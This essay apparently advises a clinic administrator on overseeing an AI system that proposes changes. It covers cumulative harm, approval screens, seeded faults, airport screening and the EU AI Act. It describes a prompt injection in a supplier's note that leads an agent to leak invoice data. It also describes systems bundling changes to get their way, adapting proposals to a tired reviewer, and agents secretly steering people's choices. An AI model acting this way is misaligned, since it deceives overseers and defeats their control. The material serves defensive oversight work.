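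The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts an extreme case invented by the philosopher Warren Quinn. A man wears a device that passes an electric current through his body, with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he can move up one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never permanently go back. He can't feel the difference between neighboring settings, so each step seems worth taking. But the highest settings are agony, and he would give up all the money to be back at 0. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, considers this kind of predicament common in ordinary life.

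The man's preferences are circular, so the consistency argument doesn't protect him. Examining the next step more closely won't help either, because he can't feel the difference. He needs to decide in advance how high he is willing to go. Similarly, the administrator can decide that the backup margin must never fall below 240 minutes. That limit allows eleven cuts of 2% and blocks the twelfth.

### Judging choices separately and together

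People can make choices that are sensible individually but plainly bad together. Tversky and Kahneman demonstrated this with two decisions, which LessWrong's *AD/BC problem* reproduces. In the first, people choose between a sure gain of $240 (A) and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000 (B). In the second, they choose between a sure loss of $750 (C) and a 75% chance of losing $1,000 (D). Most people pick A and D.

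| Combination | 25% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|
| A and D | Win $240 | Lose $760 |
| B and C | Win $250 | Lose $750 |

B and C together are $10 better whatever happens. People miss this because they consider each decision on its own, a habit called narrow bracketing.

Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009) ran a laboratory version with real money in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, and 28% of participants chose a combination that was worse than an available alternative whatever happened. The share was higher in a representative survey about larger, hypothetical sums. When they showed participants the combined outcomes instead, nobody in the laboratory made the mistake, and far fewer people did in the survey. They estimated from a statistical model of the survey answers that about 83% of people bracket narrowly.

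The consistency argument doesn't rule this out, because it applies only if the operator compares the whole service before and after each change, and someone who looks only at the part that changes isn't doing that. Unlike gambles, though, a clinic's settings don't have known odds that anyone can combine, so putting proposals side by side will help the administrator only if she can work out their combined effect.

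A number can also be easier to judge when there is another to compare it with. In the 1990s, the psychologist Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay for a used music dictionary. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered more if it was the one that looked new, but people who saw both offered more for the one with 20,000 entries. The number of entries is hard to judge without a comparison, while a torn cover is obviously a fault. An administrator who reads "keep logs for 30 days" may have the same difficulty unless the screen also shows that the clinic kept them for 150 days in January.

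### An experiment on showing the combined effect

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests whether approval screens help people notice harm that builds up over several steps. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request looks wrong.

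Eighty volunteers, 20 for each of four screens, each decided on 12 requests. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions, some openly and others only in combination with earlier steps. The simplest screen gave a short description of the action. The second added its exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third also included the user's original instructions and a full chronological log. The fourth contained the same facts as the third, but linked the relevant steps and stated their combined effect, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and this action would send it to the auditor.

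| Screen | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Instructions and log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Approvals of harmful requests fell by 30.8 percentage points from the first screen to the last, and 22.5 of those points came from adding information. After adjustment, stating the combined effect led to an estimated 7.9 points fewer harmful approvals than the plain log, but this advantage is uncertain because the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. When the harm depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with each of these two screens.

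The volunteers were unpaid, and half of the requests they saw were harmful, compared with one in twenty at the clinic. Hossain and colleagues didn't register their analysis in advance. They also made sure that every statement of the combined effect was correct. In actual use, such a statement could be wrong, and a confident error might mislead a reviewer more than a plain log would.

In a separate test, they checked whether software could find these effects by itself. Their monitor tracks which files came from which others and never reads the agent's account of its work. It caught 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, 51 when its records were incomplete, and only 16 when it had no memory of what had already happened. These were scripted tests based on 16 kinds of attack, so the exact rates may not carry over, but a checker that looks at one action at a time clearly misses most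 of this kind of harm.

The clinic can benefit without the whole monitor. When a proposal arrives, ordinary software can list every earlier change that affected the same folder, account or setting. With this software, the administrator would have seen the March entry about the patient list and the April entry about the supplier alongside the May request to merge two folders.

### Plans and single permissions

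Claude Code users reject 39% of whole plans, which show the steps together, but only 3% of single permission requests. Anthropic suggests that users scrutinize plans more, which may well be true, but the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

A plan contains many steps, and one bad step is enough to reject it. If users rejected each step with a probability of 3%, independently of the others, they would reject a plan of 16 steps with probability

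*1 − 0.97¹⁶ = 39%.*

A gap this large could therefore appear even if users pay no more attention to plans than to single requests. Even a careful user would reject few single requests, since most are probably routine. Rejecting a plan also often disrupts little and may only mean "do it differently", whereas rejecting a command interrupts work already under way.

Neither figure shows how often the users were right. To find out whether people decide better when they review a plan, someone would have to give similar people the same harmful steps, either in a plan or one at a time, and count how many each group stopped. The usage figures are a reason to run that experiment, and a modest reason for the administrator to ask for a plan when several proposals serve one purpose.

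### Comparing the service with a baseline

A baseline is a record of an earlier state of the system that the operator can compare the accumulated changes against.

1. **Save the baseline.** Ordinary software copies every setting, permission, schedule and standing instruction to storage that the system can't edit. She adds the results of her weekly measures and her main requirements, such as never losing more than one day of records.
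2. **Compare on a fixed date.** Once a month, the software lists everything that differs from the baseline. She asks whether she would approve the whole list if the system proposed it today as a single change. The date is fixed so that she can't put it off in a busy week.
3. **Limit the total change.** For a few important quantities, such as the backup margin, she sets a limit measured from the baseline, and the software holds back any proposal that would cross it.
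4. **Group related proposals.** She reads proposals that touch the same files, accounts or settings together, along with earlier approvals that touched them. The software forms the groups, because a system that formed its own could keep the March, April and May changes apart.
5. **Let some approvals expire.** A permission might end after 90 days unless she renews it.
6. **List what the system never proposed.** She writes down the problems staff complained about and the improvements she expected, then looks for them among the quarter's proposals. If there were twelve proposals to save disk space and none for a second backup location, she asks for one.
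7. **Test reversal.** On a spare computer, she undoes one approved change and checks that the service still runs. An undo step that worked in March may fail in June if later changes depend on the first.

Expiry can do harm if what happens afterward is bad. Romer and Rosenthal raised this objection to "sunset" laws, which end public programs unless legislators renew them. If nobody can tolerate the program ending, the agency can ask for more money than it would get if last year's budget continued. At the clinic, a backup schedule that expired and left no backups would force the administrator to accept whatever the system proposed next. Letting a permission expire is safer, because the system only has to start asking again. Expiry also creates work. If each week's 40 changes all expired after 90 days, she would eventually have up to 40 renewals a week as well as the new proposals.

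The limits can fail if the baseline keeps moving. If she allows the backup margin to shrink by 20% a quarter and takes a new baseline every quarter, the margin could fall to 41% of its original size within a year. She should keep the original baseline and compare against it as well. Some differences from the original will be deliberate, and she records the reason for each of those once.

Here is an invented comparison after three months.

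| What she compares | Baseline | Now | Approved changes behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days the search log goes back | 150 | 90 | 1 |
| Minutes between backup and opening time | 300 | 164 | 30 |
| Patient names the supplier can read | 0 | 3,100 | 3 |
| Accounts that can change permissions | 1 | 2 | 0 |

She chose the first difference herself. The second is the sum of thirty small cuts, so she asks the system for a plan to return the margin to at least 240 minutes. The third comes from the merged folders, so she removes the supplier's access that morning and finds out whether anyone used it. The last row worries her most because nobody approved a second account. She accepts no further permission changes until she knows who created it.

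A list of settings alone would have missed the third row, because the setting that names the supplier's folder hadn't changed. To measure the effect of the changes, the software has to log in as the supplier and count what it can open.

The monthly comparison might take two hours. She can make time for it by skipping that week's two random reviews of routine proposals, which together stop only about 0.025 harmful proposals on average. The comparison also partly replaces those reviews, because it covers the 30 or so changes a week that she never read. Nobody has tested this procedure as a whole. The evidence for it is a set of separate findings about gambles, dictionaries and approval screens, plus calculations like the ones above.

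### What larger batches cost

Even if reviewing changes together is useful, deciding on a whole week's proposals at once has several drawbacks. The most obvious is delay. The administrator would hold up good changes until the rest of the batch was ready, and some changes, such as a repair to a failing backup, shouldn't wait at all.

A reviewer who makes a single decision on a large batch also has to reject good changes or approve bad ones when the batch contains both. If 5% of proposals are harmful, 40% of ten-proposal batches contain at least one harmful proposal. If she rejects a whole batch because of one harmful proposal, she usually loses nine good changes.

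If the system can choose which changes to bundle, it regains the advantage it lost when the reviewer gained the right to amend its proposals. Suppose she wants logs kept for 90 days, and they are now kept for 150. The system proposes cutting this to 10 days, which is 20 days further from 90 than the current setting. It bundles the cut with faster searches, which she values as much as moving the setting 20 days closer to 90. The package leaves her no worse off, so she may accept it, and the system gets its favorite setting without reporting anything false. If she decided on each change separately, she would accept the faster searches and refuse the cut.

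Large batches are also harder to check and repair. Ten changes form 45 pairs that could interact, and 40 changes form 780. If the service breaks after ten changes take effect on the same night, any of them could be the cause, and undoing them one by one could take most of a day.

So she reads related proposals together but decides on each one separately, and she keeps the right to amend any of them. She lets changes that don't depend on each other take effect on different days. If searches slow down on Wednesday, she can start by checking what changed on Tuesday night.

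## Testing whether the review catches faults

Suppose the administrator has followed these procedures for several months and has approved 97% of the proposals. That figure doesn't tell her whether she is doing the job well. Each of these three operators approves 970 of 1,000 proposals:

| Operator | Harmful proposals | Harmful ones refused | Good ones refused | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, with a better system than the clinic's | 30 | 30 | 0 | 100% |
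| Fairly careful, with the clinic's system | 50 | 30 | 0 | 60% |
| Inattentive, refusing at random | 50 | 2 | 28 | 4% |

Let *h* be the share of proposals that are harmful, *c* the catch rate, and *f* the share of good proposals that the operator refuses. Then

*approval rate = 1 − [h·c + (1 − h)·f].*

That is one equation with three unknowns. Even if she knew that *h* was 5%, an approval rate of 97% would fit any catch rate from 0 to 60%.

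An approval can be right or wrong, and so can a refusal. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* describes the same four outcomes for airport staff who search bags. Counting each outcome requires knowing which bags or proposals were dangerous. The administrator seldom learns this about real proposals, so she needs some that another person already knows to be safe or dangerous.

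### Planting known faults

A seeded fault is a known fault that someone places among real proposals to measure how many the reviewers catch. Mitchell and colleagues call these faults canaries, and suggest that a reviewer who misses one should take a break, change tasks or be retrained. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) want AI companies to report what share of seeded flawed proposals their staff override. Their organisation, Apollo Research, has planted failures to test the software that monitors Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents, but Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of the human reviewers behind that software. The nearest equivalent is an Anthropic experiment in which hired testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands.

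The clinic could run its own test in six steps.

1. **Have an outsider write the faults.** This could be the administrator of another clinic or a hired technician. The outsider takes a sound old proposal and changes one thing, such as sending old scans to a disk that no backup job covers. The disk must exist and really lack a backup, or the administrator's checks will have nothing to find.
2. **Add them after the system has finished.** Ordinary software puts the seeded proposal into the week's queue, in the usual layout, where the system can't read it. The sorting rules then treat it like any other. If the administrator asks the system about a proposal it never wrote, the answer will give the test away, so the software has to send those questions to the outsider.
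3. **Leave out the working part.** The seeded proposal contains text and settings to read but no instruction that the software can carry out. The outsider approves one on a spare computer first, to make sure that nothing happens.
4. **Tell her once the decision is final.** Otherwise she may believe that the change took effect, and her records will contain an approval of something that never existed. If she missed the fault, she also learns which check would have found it.
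5. **Choose the weeks at random.** She knows that the tests exist but not when they come. An average of one a week gives 20 in about five months. A much higher rate would use up her reviewing time and make faults far more common than they really are.
6. **Plant some good proposals too.** They show how often she refuses changes she should approve.

The faults also need to vary in difficulty. *EverydayBench* (2026) planted 472 errors in AI-written work and tested whether AI judges caught them. When the error was a citation swapped for one from an unrelated site, a simple judge and a more elaborate one each caught 113 of 116. When the error was a changed value, the simple judge caught 74.2% and the elaborate one 85.8%. A test using only swapped citations would have shown no difference between the two judges. The elaborate judge also raised a false alarm on 14 of 120 unaltered pieces, which the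 researchers would not have learned from the planted errors.

### What airports learned from false threats

Airports have far more experience testing whether reviewers catch faults than AI companies do. Threat image projection adds a stored X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag, and the screener learns straight away whether they caught it. Adding threats helps counter the low-prevalence effect, which is people's tendency to miss things that rarely appear. It also gives the airport a score for each screener. Under EU rules, screeners who fall below a minimum score must retrain and pass a test before they go back to work.

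Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) studied a European airport where screeners caught 88% of the projected threats (*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). Fifty-one screeners rated 600 of the images and found 34% unrealistic. Some threats seemed to pass through other objects, and others, such as a gun on top of a small purse, lay where no attacker would hide them. Such flaws appeared in 65% of the images of loose items in a tray and 8% of the images of bags.

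Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the 88% probably overstates how many real threats the screeners would catch. The scores are still useful for comparing screeners, since those who do well on projected threats also do better on a separate certification test. For the clinic, a fall in the administrator's score from one half-year to the next is therefore more informative than the score itself, provided the faults stay equally hard to catch.

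American airports had trouble keeping tests of their screeners secret. *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the US Congress's auditors, the GAO, describes covert tests in which people carried forbidden items through checkpoints. Local Transportation Security Administration (TSA) staff usually ran the tests. When a contractor ran the same tests at 40 airports, screeners did worse than in the earlier local tests. TSA officials suspected that screeners had often known about the local ones, and staff at one small airport said they struggled to find testers the screeners wouldn't recognise. The gap narrowed after headquarters began discussing the contractor's findings with local managers.

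GAO also found that nearly 14% of airports reported no projection results in 2013. TSA had switched projection off on some new machines because the software didn't work with them. At the clinic, the outsider should therefore keep a list of planned tests and check that each one reached the queue. TSA also has a sensible way of managing difficulty. It may replace images that nearly everyone catches, and it reconsiders those that people often miss, in case they are unrealistically hard.

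### What 14 catches out of 20 can show

Suppose that the administrator catches 14 of the first 20 seeded faults, or 70%. A simple way to find the range of catch rates that fits this result is to add two catches and two misses before calculating. That gives 16 out of 24, or *p* = 0.67, and the 95% interval is

*p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ 24) = 48% to 86%.*

Her catch rate is therefore almost certainly better than the 30% assumed earlier for 15-minute reviews, but she can't tell whether it is a mediocre 50% or a good 85%. If she kept catching 70%, testing her on 80 faults would narrow the interval to between 59% and 79%, but would take a year and a half. A small clinic can use seeded faults to detect a large drop in its catch rate, but not to measure an improvement of a few points.

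The interval accounts only for sampling error. If the test faults are easier to catch than real ones, or if she reads more carefully because she expects a test, her true catch rate could be well below 48%.

The six misses may be more useful to her than the percentage. Suppose the sorting rules put three of them in the routine group, so she never opened them, and she read and approved the other three. In that case, she caught 14 of the 17 faults she read, or 82%. She needs better sorting rules to catch faults like the first three and a better way of checking to catch faults like the others.

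### Estimating what two reviews both missed

Seeded faults measure how well the reviewer catches faults that somebody thought of. Another method estimates how many real faults remain by having two people separately review the same batch of old proposals. Suppose one finds 12 faults, the other finds 10, and 6 are on both lists.

The second person found 6 of the first person's 12, or half. If that person finds half of *all* the faults, then the 10 on the second list are half of the total:

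*12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20.*

Together they found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16, so they missed about 4. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

The estimate is rough because there are so few faults. It would be 17 if the lists had shared 7 faults, and 24 if they had shared 5. Someone also has to confirm that each fault is real, because false alarms that appear on only one list raise the estimate.

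The more serious weakness is that the method assumes the two people miss faults independently. Suppose the batch contains 30 faults, and 10 of them show up only in a test restore, which neither person runs. Among the other 20, the first person finds 12 and the second finds 10, including 6 that the first also found. The estimate is still 20, which implies that they missed 4 faults. They actually missed 14, because the method can't account for faults that neither person could see.

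Song's experiment with 150 planted errors provides a way to check this, because the true number is known. Claude found 56 and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common. The method gives 56 × 64 ÷ 35, or about 102 errors, and implies that the two models missed 17. They had missed 65. An operator should read such an estimate as a minimum, particularly if both reviewers are language models or worked from the same evidence. (Reviewers who deliberately look for different things share few findings, which pushes the estimate too high.)

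### Signs that need no planted faults

The approval software can also record how the administrator works. Mitchell and colleagues propose tracking review time, refusals and requests for evidence, and rechecking past decisions. These measures are easy to collect, but a worrying result on any of them can have an innocent explanation, and a weak review can still produce good results.

| Sign of weak review | Innocent explanation | How weak review can hide |
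|---|---|---|
| Complex proposals take her no longer than simple ones | She knows this kind of change well | She leaves the screen open while doing something else |
| She stops asking for more evidence when the stakes rise | The proposals now include it | She asks, but accepts another self-report |
| She decides differently when an old proposal returns without its earlier verdict | She has learned something since | She makes the same mistake twice, or remembers her answer |
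| She often reverses changes after approving them | She follows up carefully | Nobody looks, so nobody reverses anything |

Review time on its own is a particularly poor guide to whether the review catches faults. The programming students in Wen and colleagues' study spent slightly longer on the programs that misled them more often. The operator's confidence is no better. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people worked with a coding agent whose output was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes had hidden faults. They were often highly confident while missing the hidden faults. Many ran generic checks that could not have exposed the problem, and some saw evidence of the fault and misread it.

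A combination of signs is more convincing than any one alone. If an operator's review time falls while proposals grow more complex, and she also starts missing seeded faults, fatigue or overload is a likely explanation. If she still catches the faults, she has probably just become faster. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest checking whether the system's proposals become smoother and easier to skim as the operator tires, which could reveal that the system is adapting to her approvals.

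### Surveillance and working to the measure

All of this also involves monitoring an employee. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that an employer could use the data for performance reviews, and they leave open how best to handle that. An organisation with fifty operators could show managers only group averages, but the clinic has one operator, so every figure is about her.

The reviewer is better protected if the clinic agrees in writing, before the first test, who will see the results and what they will be used for. If the results are bad, the clinic should first change the system's workload and permissions. This is fair to the reviewer, and it also keeps the results accurate, because someone who expects to be punished for a low score has a strong reason to find out when the tests are coming.

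Mitchell and colleagues also raise Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops working well once people treat it as a target. An operator could learn to recognise the outsider's writing style, as some airport screeners recognise artificial-looking images. She could also ask for evidence every time without reading it. The clinic can change the outsider occasionally, vary the kinds of fault, and avoid setting targets for review time or evidence requests. These steps can't remove the problem entirely, so the clinic should trust a rising score less than a falling one.

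### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) places the article among seven technical duties for providers, which also include risk management and record-keeping. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

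These duties do not apply yet. An amendment known as the AI Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, the new dates are:

- **2 December 2027** for stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services. The original date was 2 August 2026.
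- **2 August 2028** for high-risk AI built into products that EU safety law already covers. National Law Review lists medical devices among them.

Storing files and making backups are not in themselves high-risk uses under the Act, so the clinic's system probably falls outside Article 14. That could change if the system also sorted emergency patients by urgency or formed part of a medical device.

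Even where Article 14 applies, it sets no minimum catch rate. It requires that the provider make good oversight possible and that the overseer be able to remember that people over-trust machines, but an overseer who remembers this can still miss faults. A hospital could train its staff on automation bias, give them a stop button, and still not know whether they catch 80% of harmful proposals or 10%.

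### Whether oversight rules excuse bad systems

The policy researcher Ben Green thinks rules of this kind can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and argued that people mostly can't do what the policies ask, because they follow bad advice and override good advice. He also argued that because the policies assume people can do this, they make it easier for governments to adopt flawed systems. An agency can answer any complaint about the algorithm by pointing to the human who makes the final decision.

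The clinic could easily reason this way and buy the system because a human approves every change. That would be true, but it would be a bad reason, because the system proposes 104 harmful changes a year and about 40 of them would get past the administrator even under the sorted plan.

Green would shift the burden of proof to agencies. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show that using one is appropriate and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review that justification.

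Researchers who are more hopeful about oversight accept much of Green's evidence. Gaube and colleagues cite him when they say that oversight may sometimes be beyond human ability, but they attribute most failures to design and argue that better information, training and working conditions could reduce them. They also see oversight as one of several safeguards, so it doesn't have to catch everything. Mitchell and colleagues add that no agent will be perfect, so removing the overseer would remove a check on its mistakes.

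These replies show that oversight can be worth having, but they don't answer Green's second argument, because a safeguard that would work under good conditions can still serve as an excuse under bad ones. Seeded faults partly address this argument by providing the kind of evidence he asks for. The clinic could use them during a trial period to find out how well the administrator catches faults before it relies on the administrator's approval.

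### The moral crumple zone

The operator may also take the blame for harm she could not have prevented. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this the moral crumple zone. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the company behind it. Elish's cases include Three Mile Island, where operators were blamed even though their control panel had misled them about whether a valve was closed.

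Gaube and colleagues warn that the same danger arises when an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do it. An approval screen creates this danger almost by design, because it records who approved each change and when. If a deletion destroys patient files, the log will show that the administrator agreed to it, but not that the system's report was false or that she had nine other proposals to read that week.

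The reviewer's agreement may not reflect her own judgment. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which AI agents had secret instructions to favour one option, and people chose that option 86% of the time.

The administrator should therefore record her working conditions along with her decisions: how many proposals arrived, how many hours she had, what evidence she could get, and what she asked the clinic's owners to change. This record helps show afterwards what she could control. It is more useful if she also has the authority to change those conditions when the tests go badly.

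### When to restrict the system

The owners should agree to the rules before any results come in. If they wait, a bad score could arrive in a busy week, when they may be reluctant to restrict the system. The thresholds in this table are invented, and a clinic would set its own based on how much damage it could tolerate.

| Result | Likely problem | Response |
|---|---|---|
| She catches seeded faults early in the week and misses them later, or her review time falls as proposals grow more complex | Too much to review | **Fewer proposals:** a limit of 20 a week |
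| Two misses would have caused the same kind of lasting damage | Review is too weak a safeguard for that kind of change | **Narrower permissions:** the software blocks it, even with approval |
| She spends a full hour on a fault and misses it, and a colleague finds it | She lacks some knowledge | **A second reviewer** for that kind of change |
| She misses two faults that affect permissions, instructions, logs, alerts or reports, or the log contains one such change that nobody approved | She may no longer be able to see what the system does | **Suspension** of the system's right to propose changes to itself |
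| She catches at least 18 of 20 and refuses few of the planted good proposals | None visible | No change |

Asking for fewer proposals need not weaken supervision. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) finds that, with a reviewer who tires, safety is greatest when the software sends her only some of an agent's actions. Beyond that point, the attention lost to each extra request outweighs the scrutiny gained. The limit has to apply to what the system may propose, because if it only reduced what she reads, more changes would take effect unread.

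Suspension is the most severe response in the table, but the clinic can tolerate it because the system still stores files, answers searches and proposes ordinary changes. The software blocks any proposal that affects the system's own permissions, standing instructions, logs, alerts or weekly report, and the administrator makes those changes herself when she needs them. The system can't propose ending the suspension, which lasts until the supplier has explained the cause and the administrator has caught, say, nine of the next ten seeded faults of that kind.

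Her score of 14 out of 20 could trigger two of these rules, depending on which six faults she missed. Suppose the three she never opened all moved scans to disks without a backup. The software would then block moves to any disk that isn't on her own backup list. If two of the three she read and approved removed warnings from the weekly report, she would suspend the system's right to propose changes to itself the same day, and put the warnings she relies on into a report that the system doesn't write.
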